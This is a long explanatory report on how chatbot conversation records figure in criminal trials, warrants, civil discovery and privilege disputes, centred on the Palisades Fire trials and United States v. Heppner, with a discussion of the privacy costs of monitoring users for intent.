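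The Terrorism Act 2006 covers "any conduct" in preparation for an act of terrorism, if the person intends to commit one or help someone else to. A man may therefore commit this offence, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, just by asking a chatbot to plan a route for an attack, but prosecutors must prove that he meant to carry out the attack. The Terrorism Act 2000 also makes it an offence to collect or view information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist, even without a terrorist aim, unless the person has a reasonable excuse such as journalism or academic research. Someone who saved a chatbot's bomb-making instructions out of curiosity could therefore be prosecuted, while a novelist's plot outline would normally fall outside the offence because it gives no practical help.

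The rules on bad character differ even more. The Criminal Justice Act 2003 lets prosecutors argue that a defendant has a propensity to commit the kind of offence charged, which is the reasoning that Rule 404(b) forbids. If the restaurant owner had an earlier conviction for arson, an English jury might hear about it as evidence of propensity, whereas American federal prosecutors would need another reason to introduce it. If the defendant asks the English judge to exclude such evidence, the judge must consider how long ago the earlier conduct took place and must exclude the evidence if it would make the trial too unfair.

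The picture he requested in March probably wouldn't count as bad character in England, because the Act defines misconduct as an offence or "other reprehensible behaviour". Prosecutors could offer it as ordinary evidence if it was relevant, but the judge could still exclude it as unfair.

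## What happened when prompts and chat records reached court?

Jonathan Rinderknecht, a former Uber driver, stood trial twice in 2026 for starting the blaze that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. At the first trial, prosecutors emphasized what he had written to ChatGPT, and ten of the twelve jurors voted to acquit him. A second jury convicted him five months later. Comparing the two trials doesn't show how useful chat records are as evidence, because too much else changed between them.

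### The case apart from the chats

A brush fire started in a clearing above Pacific Palisades shortly after midnight on 1 January 2025. Firefighters thought they had put it out. According to prosecutors, it smouldered underground until 7 January, when strong winds revived it as the Palisades Fire. That fire killed 12 people and destroyed thousands of buildings.

Investigators identified Rinderknecht from phone location data and security cameras and then obtained more than 40 search warrants, according to *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant's State of Mind* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Before they read his chats, they had reason to think he had been at the scene, so the prior odds were far higher than for a user whom a company's software picks out of millions.

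His lawyer, Steve Haney, accepted that Rinderknecht had been there. Rinderknecht called 911 more than a dozen times, drove away, then followed a fire engine back up the hill and filmed the flames. Investigators later found a barbecue lighter with his DNA on it in his car. They concluded that an open flame had started the fire but couldn't prove it came from a lighter, according to Claims Journal's *10 Jurors Said Palisades Fire Suspect Isn’t Guilty* (2026).

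The defence blamed New Year fireworks for the fire. Residents testified to explosions and flashes of light, and a security guard said he had seen teenage boys coming down from the trail. Government witnesses replied that fireworks couldn't have started it in that night's conditions, and that none appeared near the clearing in thousands of hours of footage. Rinderknecht had told investigators he saw "zero fireworks", according to Hannah, Watt and Andone, in *The Palisades Fire arson trial ended in a jury deadlock and mistrial*.

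Jurors therefore had to decide whether a man who was near the fire when it started had lit it. The chats were useful only if they helped jurors tell whether an angry man had lit the fire or come across it.

### What the first jury learned about his chats

Michael Montevidoni, the lead investigator, went through more than 8,000 of Rinderknecht's exchanges with ChatGPT. He told jurors that Rinderknecht had used it as a "diary", writing about his loneliness, his relationships, climate change and the power of the rich. "Why am I so angry all the time?" Rinderknecht asked in one exchange. In another, he said the cost of living made him anxious.

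In July 2024, more than five months before the fire, he also asked for a picture with "Mother Nature on one side and corporations on the other", according to *ATF Agent Reveals Palisades Arson Suspect's Fire-Focused Internet Use in Testimony*. Many of his picture requests were for burning forests. He repeatedly asked for a city engulfed in flames and floods, and he cursed at ChatGPT when it told him the scene was too violent, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026).

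Jurors heard about these requests even though Judge Anne Hwang had barred AI images of a burning city, which Haney called "very, very prejudicial", according to the Associated Press. Prosecutors also said in June that the defendant's phone contained an image of a burning city, according to Firehouse's *Feds Tell Jurors Revenge Reason for Deadly Palisades Fire* (2026). The judge may have excluded particular pictures but let prosecutors describe the requests, or she may have changed her ruling.

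The requests are reasonable evidence of a grievance. Montevidoni said dozens of the pictures showed wealthy people dining and enjoying themselves, indifferent to the destruction around them. A man with that grievance might want to burn a rich neighbourhood, so prosecutors can use the requests to argue motive. But the pictures seem to blame the rich for the destruction, much as a campaign poster about climate change might. Haney told jurors his client had never expressed a desire to set a fire himself.

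Eighty requests for such pictures would be 1% of 8,000 exchanges, so a juror who saw only those 80 would get a very distorted idea of what he used ChatGPT for. The requests may still have some value as evidence, because most people have probably never asked for such a picture.

The cursing adds little evidence of intent, because Kireyev found that hostile replies to a refusal are fairly common. Someone who swears at a chatbot for refusing to draw a picture may be angry at the rich, at the software, or at having to rewrite the prompt.

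Prosecutors also called Kevin Kelm, an expert on how arsonists behave, who testified that Rinderknecht's behaviour was consistent with that of an arsonist motivated by "societal revenge". This match would be informative only if the same behaviour were much less common among angry people who don't start fires, but many people resent billionaires, feel lonely on New Year's Eve and complain to a chatbot.

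Hwang told jurors that they could use the ChatGPT records and internet searches as evidence of motive, state of mind or intent, but not of the central arson claims. This instruction is hard to follow, because a juror who decides that a man wanted revenge is more likely to believe that he lit the fire.

### The question about a cigarette

Rinderknecht's most important message came on the night of the fire. After calling 911, he asked ChatGPT whether you are at fault if a fire starts "because of your cigarettes", according to the affidavit quoted in Levenson's *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations*. His phone's screen recording captured both the calls and the question.

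Prosecutors argued that he was creating evidence of an innocent explanation, and of his efforts to help, in case anyone suspected him. The defence said he had behaved like a concerned citizen throughout. Neither side argued a third possibility, that he feared he had started the fire by accident.

Some invented numbers show how these explanations compare. Suppose the following people would ask this question beside a new fire:

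- 5% of arsonists, to prepare an excuse
- 20% of people who fear that their own cigarette caused it
- 0.1% of other bystanders

An arsonist is then 50 times as likely as an ordinary bystander to ask the question (5 ÷ 0.1), but only a quarter as likely as a worried smoker (5 ÷ 20). The question would suggest that Rinderknecht was thinking about his own responsibility, but it would not show whether he had lit the fire deliberately.

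Investigators had ruled out a cigarette as the cause. This weakens the accidental explanation but doesn't eliminate it. A man standing in the dark beside a fire wouldn't know what investigators would conclude weeks later, and he could have mistakenly worried that a cigarette had started it.

The screen recording makes the prosecution's theory more plausible, since few people record themselves asking a chatbot a question. However, several of the defendant's early 911 calls failed because of poor reception. He might have started recording to prove that he had tried to report the fire, and still been recording when he asked the question. Jurors would need to know when he started and stopped recording to choose between these explanations.

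### What he asked afterwards

Rinderknecht's later messages raised similar problems. Investigators interviewed him in late January 2025 and seized his devices. Montevidoni testified that about a week later Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT how to make sure all the media and messages in an iCloud account had been deleted. In February he offered investigators another Apple device while trying to negotiate with them. They never gained access to everything in the account.

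A guilty man would have a reason to delete his files after federal agents had taken his devices, but an innocent man who feared government surveillance might do the same. Montevidoni also testified that Rinderknecht had expressed paranoia about such surveillance to ChatGPT, so other entries in the "diary" offer an innocent explanation for one of its most suspicious entries.

In the summer of 2025, according to Montevidoni, Rinderknecht asked ChatGPT for the address of the chief executive of DoorDash, a delivery company, and said he was going to kill him. He also asked whether the man had security cameras and whether his children were at home. These messages are much more alarming than any picture of a burning city, and a company's reviewer would have had good reason to take them seriously. But they are poor evidence about the fire, because he wrote them months later, about a different crime,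 and after he had been under investigation for some time, which might have made him angrier.

Prosecutors also told jurors how often Rinderknecht had searched for news of the Palisades Fire. Haney pointed out that many other people had done the same. Montevidoni replied that he was more concerned about the number of searches and the days over which Rinderknecht made them. A comparison with other people in Los Angeles that week, a large share of whom were probably searching constantly, would have been more useful.

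### The missing searches and the excluded threat

Haney's best argument from the digital evidence was that investigators had found no purchases of fire-starting materials and, as Montevidoni agreed, no searches on the devices about arson or what to use to start a fire.

The lack of searches about starting fires probably should not have helped Rinderknecht much. Someone planning to poison a person might need to look up a dose, but almost anyone can set fire to dry brush with a lighter. If, hypothetically, 10% of people who start brush fires look up how to do it and no innocent people do, then finding no searches has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 1, or 0.9, which would hardly change the odds of guilt. The missing searches mostly show that this prosecution lacked a kind of evidence that has been persuasive in some murder cases.

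The jury also didn't hear everything investigators had found. Rinderknecht had told ChatGPT that he once burned a Bible and "felt so liberated", and he had allegedly threatened to burn down his sister's house. Hwang ruled before the trial that both pieces of evidence were too prejudicial. When Haney asked about the missing searches, prosecutors argued that he had given jurors a false impression and that the prosecution should be allowed to correct it.

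Haney replied that burning a Bible was a religious protest, and that the threat came during a family argument five months after the fire. Hwang barred evidence of both, but she warned Haney not to tell jurors that his client had no history of burning things or threatening to, according to the Miami Herald's *In Palisades fire trial, judge bars evidence of alleged burned Bible*.

The same threat had helped persuade judges that Rinderknecht was dangerous enough to keep in custody. Judges deciding on custody before trial don't have to follow the rules of evidence that apply before a jury. They also consider whether a defendant might start a fire in the future, and a threat to burn a house is relevant to that even if it is unfair to use it as proof that he started an earlier one.

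### Why the first jury didn't convict

On 26 June 2026, Hwang declared a mistrial because the jurors couldn't agree on any of the three charges. Ten had voted for acquittal.

One of the ten, who gave her name as Syrena, told reporters there was "just not enough proof" and that prosecutors hadn't convinced her Rinderknecht was alone in the area. The chats didn't persuade her either. She said he was "just being human" and that she often talked to ChatGPT herself. "It made me angry that they were putting his character down," she said.

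Her reaction suggests that chat evidence can hurt the prosecution's case. A juror who confides in a chatbot may find the defendant's messages familiar and resent prosecutors for reading them aloud. But she was only one juror, and the other nine might have found the chats disturbing and still had doubts about the fireworks.

Syrena also said that, even if Rinderknecht had started the first fire, she wouldn't hold him responsible for the whole disaster. The charges at this trial covered both fires. Gorin, a legal commentator, told the Daily Journal that connecting them was the hardest part of the case. No message to ChatGPT could help establish that connection, because it depended on what had happened underground in the roots of burned brush.

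### The second trial

Before the retrial, prosecutors dropped one of the three charges, for setting fire to timber. They also rewrote the first of the remaining two to refer only to the New Year's fire, according to *Jury Deliberations Underway in Second Palisades Arson Trial* (2026). Jurors could now convict Rinderknecht on that count without deciding whether he was responsible for what happened on 7 January.

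The theory of motive stayed much the same. Prosecutor Matt O'Brien told the second jury that anger, loneliness and a desire for revenge had driven Rinderknecht to start the fire. O'Brien conceded that nobody had seen Rinderknecht do it, but cited witnesses, surveillance video, phone data and the analysis of how the fire had spread. He also said that Rinderknecht had lied to investigators during an eight-hour interview. Haney again blamed fireworks and said there was no direct physical evidence.

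That account of the arguments doesn't mention ChatGPT. Prosecutors may have used fewer of the chats after the first jury's reaction, or they may have used the same ones and emphasised other evidence at the end. To argue that Rinderknecht acted out of revenge, they probably needed some evidence of what he had said or written. The news coverage doesn't show which messages the second jury saw, but the trial transcript and exhibit list would.

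On 20 November 2026, the jury convicted him on both counts. Hwang is due to sentence him on 17 March 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire* (2026). Jurors reportedly cited his own testimony as key evidence (Eastman, 2026, *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial*), although readers could take the IBTimes UK headline to mean that his question about a cigarette had convicted him.

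The chats may still have been important. When a defendant testifies, prosecutors can ask him to explain his messages. If jurors found his explanation of the cigarette question unconvincing, for example, they might describe his testimony as the decisive evidence, even though prosecutors had asked about it because of the chat record.

### Why the verdict can't show how much the chats counted

The second jury had different members, considered different charges and perhaps saw a different selection of messages, and its members reportedly relied on Rinderknecht's testimony. Any of these could have changed the result. Jurors also reach a guilty verdict on the evidence as a whole and don't have to give reasons for each part of it.

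The chats could have had the same weight in both trials. Suppose they tripled the odds that Rinderknecht had lit the fire. If the other evidence had left a juror at even odds, the chats would raise the probability of guilt to 75%, which few people would consider proof beyond reasonable doubt. If better testimony or a narrower charge had already raised the odds to 9 to 1, they would raise the probability to 96%. The law doesn't set a percentage for reasonable doubt, but a juror could easily acquit at 75% and convict at 96%.

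Jurors discuss a case together and persuade one another, so two votes out of twelve at the first trial and twelve out of twelve at the second also don't amount to 24 separate measurements. A researcher could get a better estimate by showing the same trial to many mock juries, half of them with the chat records and half without. Real verdicts can't provide that comparison because courts don't try the same defendant dozens of times.

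### Records closer to the crime

Rinderknecht's images were far removed from the fire in both time and content. Prosecutors in other cases have had records closer to the act. Levenson mentions a 2024 murder trial in Virginia that ended in a conviction and in which a conversation with Snapchat's chatbot was "key evidence". The article doesn't give the conversation's wording or timing, so readers can't judge what it added.

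Three other cases are more informative. In Florida, prosecutors have charged a man with murdering two graduate students, including his roommate. In Missouri, a student entered a plea over vandalised cars after police found a ChatGPT conversation about the damage. The Massachusetts murder case against Brian Walshe involved Google searches instead of chatbot prompts, but it shows how a jury can use questions someone asks after a death.

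| Record | When the person wrote it | What it can help to prove | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rinderknecht's requests for burning cities and forests | Months before the fire | Hostility to the rich, a possible motive | Phone location, video, his own statements |
| The Florida man's alleged question about a human in a garbage bag | Days before the students disappeared | Planning to dispose of a body | A victim's body in a garbage bag |
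| Rinderknecht's question about a cigarette | Shortly after the fire started | Worry about blame, or a prepared excuse | Phone location, video, his own statements |
| Walshe's searches about disposing of a body | After his wife's death | Concealment | Discarded items with her DNA on them |
| The Missouri student's messages about smashing cars | Shortly after the damage | That he did it | Phone location |

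The table isn't ordered by strength of evidence. Rinderknecht asked about the cigarette within minutes or hours of the fire, but his question has several possible explanations. The alleged question in Florida came earlier and may be much stronger evidence because it matches something investigators later found.

#### Planning questions

According to the Florida prosecutors' affidavit, the man asked ChatGPT on 13 April 2026 what would happen if someone put a human in a black garbage bag and threw it in a dumpster. ChatGPT replied that this sounded dangerous. He then allegedly asked, "How would they find out." The two students disappeared days later. Officials found one student's body in a garbage bag and other human remains in a second bag. He hadn't entered a plea when Levenson wrote, and the case is still pending.

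If prosecutors prove that he wrote these messages, the follow-up may be worse for him than the original question. A curious person might ask what happens to a body in a dumpster. But after a warning that this sounded dangerous, he allegedly asked how anyone would find out. A novelist might ask that too, but an innocent roommate would need an explanation for why the question so closely matched what happened to a man he lived with.

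The affidavit also alleges that, before and after the disappearances, he asked whether he could keep a gun at home without a licence and whether someone could change a car's identification number. These questions could be evidence of a plan if investigators connect a gun or a car to the killings, but gun owners and people buying used cars might ask them too.

On 19 April he allegedly asked whether his neighbours would hear his gun. That could be evidence of planning if the students were still alive. If they were already dead, it might show that he was worried about what the neighbours had heard, or it might have nothing to do with the deaths. Four days later he allegedly asked what "missing endangered adult" meant, which any roommate of a missing person might ask after reading a police notice. Listing all of these questions together in an affidavit can make the weak ones look stronger than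 they are.

The time of a question can be in dispute. Prosecutors accused Karen Read of killing her boyfriend, a Boston police officer found dead in the snow. A witness at her trials had searched for how long it takes to die in the cold. The defence dated the search to 2.27 a.m., hours before anyone reported finding him, which would have cast suspicion on the witness. Prosecution experts said that the witness had opened the browser tab at that time but typed the search after he was found, when the question would have been natural. Jurors acquitted Read of the most serious charges. Timestamps on a chatbot's server could prevent some of these disputes.

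#### Questions about concealment

Brian Walshe searched for "10 ways to dispose of a dead body" and looked up whether prosecutors could charge someone with murder without a body. Before his trial, he pleaded guilty to disposing of his wife's body and misleading the police, but he denied killing her. His lawyers said he had found her dead in bed and panicked.

The searches were strong evidence that he wanted to hide a body, which he had already admitted by then. They were weaker evidence of murder, because a man who panicked after a sudden death might make the same searches. Prosecutors needed other evidence, including evidence about the marriage and a possible motive, to show that he had killed her intentionally. The jury convicted him of first-degree murder.

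Rinderknecht's question about deleting his iCloud files is more ambiguous than Walshe's searches about disposing of a body, because nearly everybody has files they would rather the police didn't read. A question about concealment is most useful as evidence when it is about something a person would have reason to hide only because of the crime.

#### Admissions

The Missouri case involved the most direct kind of record. Somebody damaged 17 cars in a university car park one night in August 2025. Police searching a student's phone found a ChatGPT conversation from shortly afterwards in which he described smashing cars and asked whether anyone could tell it was him. The phone's location data placed him near the scene.

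An admission like this can identify who committed the act, which Rinderknecht's pictures couldn't do. It is much weaker evidence of planning, because someone who damages cars on a drunken impulse and someone who has prepared for a week might both ask afterwards if they are in trouble.

People can also tell a chatbot things that aren't true. The Florida man whom OpenAI reported may have done so about his guns. An admission is therefore much more convincing if it contains a detail that only the culprit would know, or if other evidence confirms it. In Missouri, the location data made it hard to dismiss the messages as a joke or a story.

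The case ended with a plea, so no jury had to decide how much weight to give the conversation. The student might have entered the same plea if police had found only the location data. Defendants also consider the likely sentence and the cost of a trial, so a plea that follows a damaging chat record wasn't necessarily caused by it.

### What a list of cases can't show

In August 2026, the Washington Post counted 12 public criminal cases involving chatbot records. The count is evidence that police and prosecutors now look for these records when dealing with very different kinds of crime. It can't show how often a suspicious prompt comes from someone who has committed or is planning a crime.

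If one in every ten million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users asked each week how to get rid of a body for a harmless reason, such as writing a detective story, there would be 80 such questions a week, or more than 4,000 a year. If all 12 defendants were guilty and had each asked a chatbot the same question, the newspaper could find them through court records, but the harmless questions would not appear there. Its list would therefore show a perfect association between the question and murder, even though fewer than one in 300 of the people asking had killed anyone.

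The list also doesn't show how often guilty people leave such records. If police read a murderer's chats and find only recipes and homework, prosecutors have no reason to mention them in an affidavit. In Rinderknecht's case, for example, investigators read thousands of his messages and found no question about how to start a fire.

Public collections of conversations could supply part of the missing comparison, but even WildChat's 4.8 million conversations would probably not include a question that only one user in ten million asks. An AI company could search a much larger sample and publish how many people ask each kind of question, without naming them. Lawyers on both sides could then tell jurors how unusual a prompt is, although some of the people counted might have harmful aims that nobody has discovered.

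## What does monitoring for intent cost in privacy?

A filter that blocks single messages can discard each one after checking it. To infer what a user intends, a company has to keep earlier messages, connect them to the same person and often show them to an employee. Police and people involved in lawsuits can then try to obtain those records.

### Why inferring intent takes more data

The man who asked a chatbot for his former girlfriend's address called her an old friend, which contradicted what he had written in an earlier chat. To notice this, the company must still have the earlier chat and know that the same person wrote both. If he had written the earlier chat six weeks before and deleted it the same day, OpenAI would have erased it by then, since it usually erases deleted chats within 30 days. To catch him, the company would have to keep everyone's deleted chats for longer, because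 nobody knows in advance whose will matter.

To recognise a banned user who returns, the company also has to keep something that identifies them, such as a phone number or device identifier, and compare new accounts with it. The company might then suspect someone who shares a computer with a banned brother.

Human review adds a different kind of intrusion. Most of the people whose chats a reviewer reads may be harmless. Even if they keep their accounts and never find out, a stranger will have read what they wrote about their marriages or health.

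These records can be very revealing. Best Lawyers contrasts a search of a few words with a prompt, which is often a paragraph of someone reasoning aloud. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) quotes Michael Price, who directs litigation on police searches for an association of defence lawyers, as saying of chat logs that "there's no guessing at what your thought process is". The logs can be as private as he suggests, though they show a person's thinking less clearly than he claims.

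### The legal routes to a chat record

Police often don't need the AI company to get someone's chats. Price said that chats usually reach criminal cases because the person let officers look through their phone. The Missouri student who damaged 17 cars had agreed to such a search. Without consent, American police generally need a warrant, which a judge issues when there is probable cause to expect that the search will find evidence of a crime.

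When police do go to the company, the rules depend on what they want. The middle three rows of this table follow OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) for users in the United States:

| Route | What it can reach | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Search of a phone or computer | Chats the device stores or can open | The owner's consent or, generally, a warrant |
| Subpoena to the company | Name, email address, payment details and similar data, but no chats | A formal legal demand, usually without a finding of probable cause |
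| Warrant to the company | Prompts, responses and uploaded files | A judge's finding of probable cause |
| Emergency request | Data needed to prevent death or serious injury | The company's own belief that the danger is real |
| Civil discovery | Chats relevant to a lawsuit | A demand from the other side, which a judge can limit |

Police can also ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data while they seek a warrant. OpenAI will do so for 90 days, and for another 90 if they ask again. A chat the user has deleted could therefore survive about six more months if the request arrives before OpenAI has erased it.

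In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that American law already requires a warrant for chats. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law, protects the contents of electronic communications, and courts have long treated what people type into websites as communications even though only a computer receives it. The government seems to agree, since investigators cited the Act when seeking a warrant for ChatGPT records, though Pfefferkorn concedes they may have copied the wording from a warrant for emails. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has a less clear policy than OpenAI because it lists a subpoena, a court order or a warrant as possible "appropriate legal process".

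### How often governments ask

OpenAI publishes separate counts for requests received and requests that led it to disclose data. The figures for late 2024 and late 2025 come from two editions of OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, and those for 2026 from OpenAI's transparency page, which gives only requests received:

| Period | Type of request | Received | Led to disclosure | Accounts disclosed |
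|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | Non-content | 57 | 43 | 114 |
| | Content | 13 | 10 | 17 |
| | Emergency | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | Non-content | 224 | 146 | 307 |
| | Content | 75 | 62 | 84 |
| | Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| January–June 2026 | Non-content | 620 | – | – |
| | Content | 146 | – | – |
| | Emergency | 28 | – | – |

Requests to OpenAI for content nearly doubled from late 2025 to 2026, but disclosures may not have. The figure 146 appears in both periods, but in late 2025 it was the number of non-content requests that led to disclosure, and in 2026 it was the number of content requests received.

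Waldvogel and De Vynck report that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in late 2025. That figure covers only accounts whose content it disclosed. Police also received names, payment details or similar data for 307 accounts, which may include some of the same accounts. OpenAI reports national security demands separately, and only as a range from 0 to 249.

Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* lists far fewer requests for the second half of 2025. The company received two requests for content, covering eight accounts, and provided data in response to both. It provided data for 7 of 20 non-content requests. Police also asked it to preserve data from 29 accounts.

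Even OpenAI's numbers are tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but they exclude phone searches and the reports OpenAI makes on its own initiative. OpenAI made more than 200 such reports between July and September 2026, according to Rijo, while it received an average of 73 content requests a quarter in the first half of the year. It may now contact the police about users' chats more often than it receives warrants for them.

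### Warrants that start from a prompt

In 2025, US investigators used a warrant to ask OpenAI to identify a user from prompts. With most warrants, investigators already have a suspect and seek that person's records. *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) revealed the case after a court in Maine unsealed the warrant.

Federal agents were trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. An undercover agent had been chatting with the administrator, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and responses. The prompts had nothing to do with abuse. In one, the administrator asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*.

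*Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) discusses a warrant that required OpenAI to find a user's account and provide the user's name, address, payment data and other conversations. OpenAI sent a spreadsheet, and the government arrested a suspect. The investigators used the prompts to identify the user and didn't need to infer any intent from them.

Pfefferkorn considers this warrant narrow enough because it sought whichever account had entered one specific prompt and received two long, specific responses. The responses probably narrowed the search most. Thousands of people may paste the same popular prompt, but a chatbot varies its wording, so two users are very unlikely to get the same long answer.

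A warrant for everyone who asked a certain question would be much broader. If 80 people a week have a harmless reason for asking ChatGPT how to get rid of a body, as in the earlier example, a warrant covering four weeks would give police investigating one murder the names, and perhaps the chats, of about 320 innocent people. Most of them would presumably be crime writers or fans of detective stories.

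OpenAI's policy says a request must "unambiguously identify" the account or accounts. Pfefferkorn asks how the company would apply that rule to a prompt that matches many users. She also warns that such demands can multiply once a company starts complying. Geofence warrants, which seek data on everyone near a certain place, grew to more than a quarter of all warrants Google received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them.

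In *Chatrie v. United States*, police had used a geofence warrant to obtain about two hours of a robbery suspect's location data from Google. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, even though he had shared the data with a company. It left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) suggests that the decision may also affect warrants for data on everyone who entered a particular search term.

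Colorado's highest court had already considered such a warrant in *People v. Seymour* (2023), an arson case in which police asked Google who had searched for the address of the burned house. The court recognised a privacy interest in a person's search history but allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. A prompt usually contains more of a person's thinking than an address does, so the argument for protecting it should be at least as strong.

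### Chat records in civil lawsuits

People can lose control of their chats even when nobody suspects them of a crime. A teenager identified in court papers as R.K.C. sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube in 2023, claiming their apps had addicted him and damaged his mental health. The companies denied it, and their lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history.

In October 2024, when he was 14, R.K.C. told ChatGPT that his father expected a settlement worth a million dollars. According to Waldvogel and De Vynck, his father also asked what would make him happy if this didn't. The boy asked what his father meant. The exchange is better evidence of what the father said than of what the boy wanted, but a defence lawyer might use it to suggest that the family wanted money.

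R.K.C. settled with three of the companies and dropped his case against Meta. His lawyer said the chats had "no bearing" on the outcome, but they still became part of the public record, along with other intimate conversations.

Courts can also use chats to decide a dispute about evidence. In a Michigan case, a tyre salesman's former employer accused him of soliciting its customers for a rival. His lawyer volunteered a full search of his devices, which showed that the salesman had asked ChatGPT whether Yahoo could recover an email he had deleted. The judge found "compelling evidence" that the salesman had intentionally held back information, and ordered him to pay some of the employer's legal fees.

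Litigants can also request a user's chats from the AI company. OpenAI notifies users before disclosing their data in a civil case where it legally can, and may object if the litigant hasn't first tried to get the records from the user (OpenAI, 2026). It is less able to refuse when it is a defendant. A California judge ordered it to give an alleged stalker's chats to the lawyers of the woman suing OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. In a copyright suit by the New York Times, a judge ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations, Malkin writes. Almost none of those users had any connection to the dispute.

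### United States v. Heppner

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a federal fraud investigation. He had lawyers, but he used Claude on his own initiative to prepare reports on his possible defence. FBI agents searched his home with a warrant and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

His lawyers claimed attorney–client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Privilege can keep prosecutors from reading a document even when they have a valid warrant. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, rejected the claim for three reasons:

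1. Claude isn't a lawyer. This was enough to defeat the claim.
2. The exchanges weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let it train on users' chats and disclose them to third parties, including regulators.
3. Heppner wasn't using Claude to get legal advice in the relevant sense. His lawyers hadn't told him to use it, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice. Rakoff thought this question might be closer.

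The documents didn't become privileged when Heppner later gave them to his lawyers. If he had typed in their advice, he had also given up the privilege in that advice.

Rakoff also rejected protection under the work-product doctrine, which shields material prepared for a legal case. He read his circuit's precedents as protecting lawyers' thinking, and Heppner's lawyers had neither requested the documents nor shaped the strategy in them. A jury convicted Heppner in May, but this doesn't show that the documents contributed to the verdict.

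The ruling doesn't settle whether privilege applies when a lawyer tells a client to use an AI tool. Rakoff wrote that Claude might then arguably function like an expert working for the lawyer, and privilege can cover communications with such an expert. A business contract that forbids training and disclosure could also weaken his second reason, though Claude still wouldn't be a lawyer.

Other courts have protected people who represent themselves. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal judge in Michigan let a woman withhold material she prepared with ChatGPT for her employment case, reasoning that AI programs are "tools, not persons". A Colorado judge largely agreed in *Morgan v. V2X*, but made the plaintiff name the tool he used. In June, a New York state judge blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for the ChatGPT records of a man defending himself in a business dispute, according to The Law Reporters'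 *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). The other side plans to appeal. These were civil cases about work product, so they don't directly contradict *Heppner*.

Critics of *Heppner* argue that typing into Claude is more like using an online word processor than telling a secret to another person. Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026) reply in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* that models can sometimes reproduce text from their training data, so another user might conceivably see what Heppner wrote, though they admit the risk may be very small. It should be smaller still for users who opt out of training, which suggests that the same confidentiality rule shouldn't apply to every account.

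### Should conversations with AI have their own privilege?

Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for an "AI privilege" like the one that protects conversations with doctors and lawyers. Legal commentators disagree about whether existing privileges cover people who discuss their own cases with a chatbot (Roth and Wexler, 2026).

The main argument for a new privilege is that it would let people speak candidly. DT Next's *Chatbot confessions*, an opinion essay, argues that people censor themselves without an assurance of privacy, and that many now treat AI systems as conversation partners. Someone who can't afford a therapist, or is too ashamed to see one, may have nobody else to ask. It seems unfair to deny a 14-year-old talking to ChatGPT the protection a rich man has with his psychiatrist.

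*Against an AI Privilege* (Robbins, 2025) rejects the arguments for a privilege based on candour and personal autonomy. Rakoff cites the essay for the view that recognised privileges require a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and can face discipline. An AI company has no comparable duties. Supporters of a privilege also need to show that many people would speak more openly with one, since hundreds of millions already use chatbots without it.

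A privilege would deprive courts of evidence, including some that could help innocent defendants. Karen Read's lawyers, for example, used a witness's internet search to cast suspicion on the witness. A privilege could also help AI companies in lawsuits against them. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* raises this concern in discussing the New York Times case.

The effect of an AI privilege would depend largely on its exceptions. Attorney–client privilege doesn't cover a client who seeks help with a future crime. If an AI privilege had the same exception, prosecutors could still use a question about how to hide a murder the user was planning. They might not be able to use an admission made after the crime, such as the Missouri student's messages about smashing cars. A rule about evidence in court also wouldn't necessarily stop a company from reading chats or warning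 the police.

*Confidentiality of AI Conversations* (Vyas, 2026) proposes a narrower rule that would extend work-product protection to the AI chats of people who represent themselves. This would help those who can't afford a lawyer without protecting every conversation. It wouldn't help R.K.C., who had lawyers and wasn't asking for help with his case.

### What safeguards protect and what they give up

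Companies can reduce the intrusion, but most ways of doing so also make some harmful users harder to find:

| Safeguard | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Old chats, from police, litigants and hackers | Plans that develop over months |
| Aggregate analysis | The identity of individual users | A lone planner whose chats resemble nobody else's |
| Separate review teams | The link between a chat and a name | Quick checks against evidence from outside the chat |
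| Notice and appeal | The chance to contest a disclosure or a ban | Secrecy, which may matter if a user could destroy evidence |
| Local models | Chats, from the company and anyone who asks it for them | All detection by the company |

Short retention protects against every outside demand, since a company can't hand over what it has erased. But a court can suspend deletion, as in the New York Times case, where the judge told OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. Erasing chats can also hurt an innocent user if a suspicious picture survives but the conversation that explains it doesn't.

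Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, is an example of aggregate analysis. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries, titles each group, and removes groups with too few users. Analysts might then learn, without reading any chats, that many people ask about tenants' rights.

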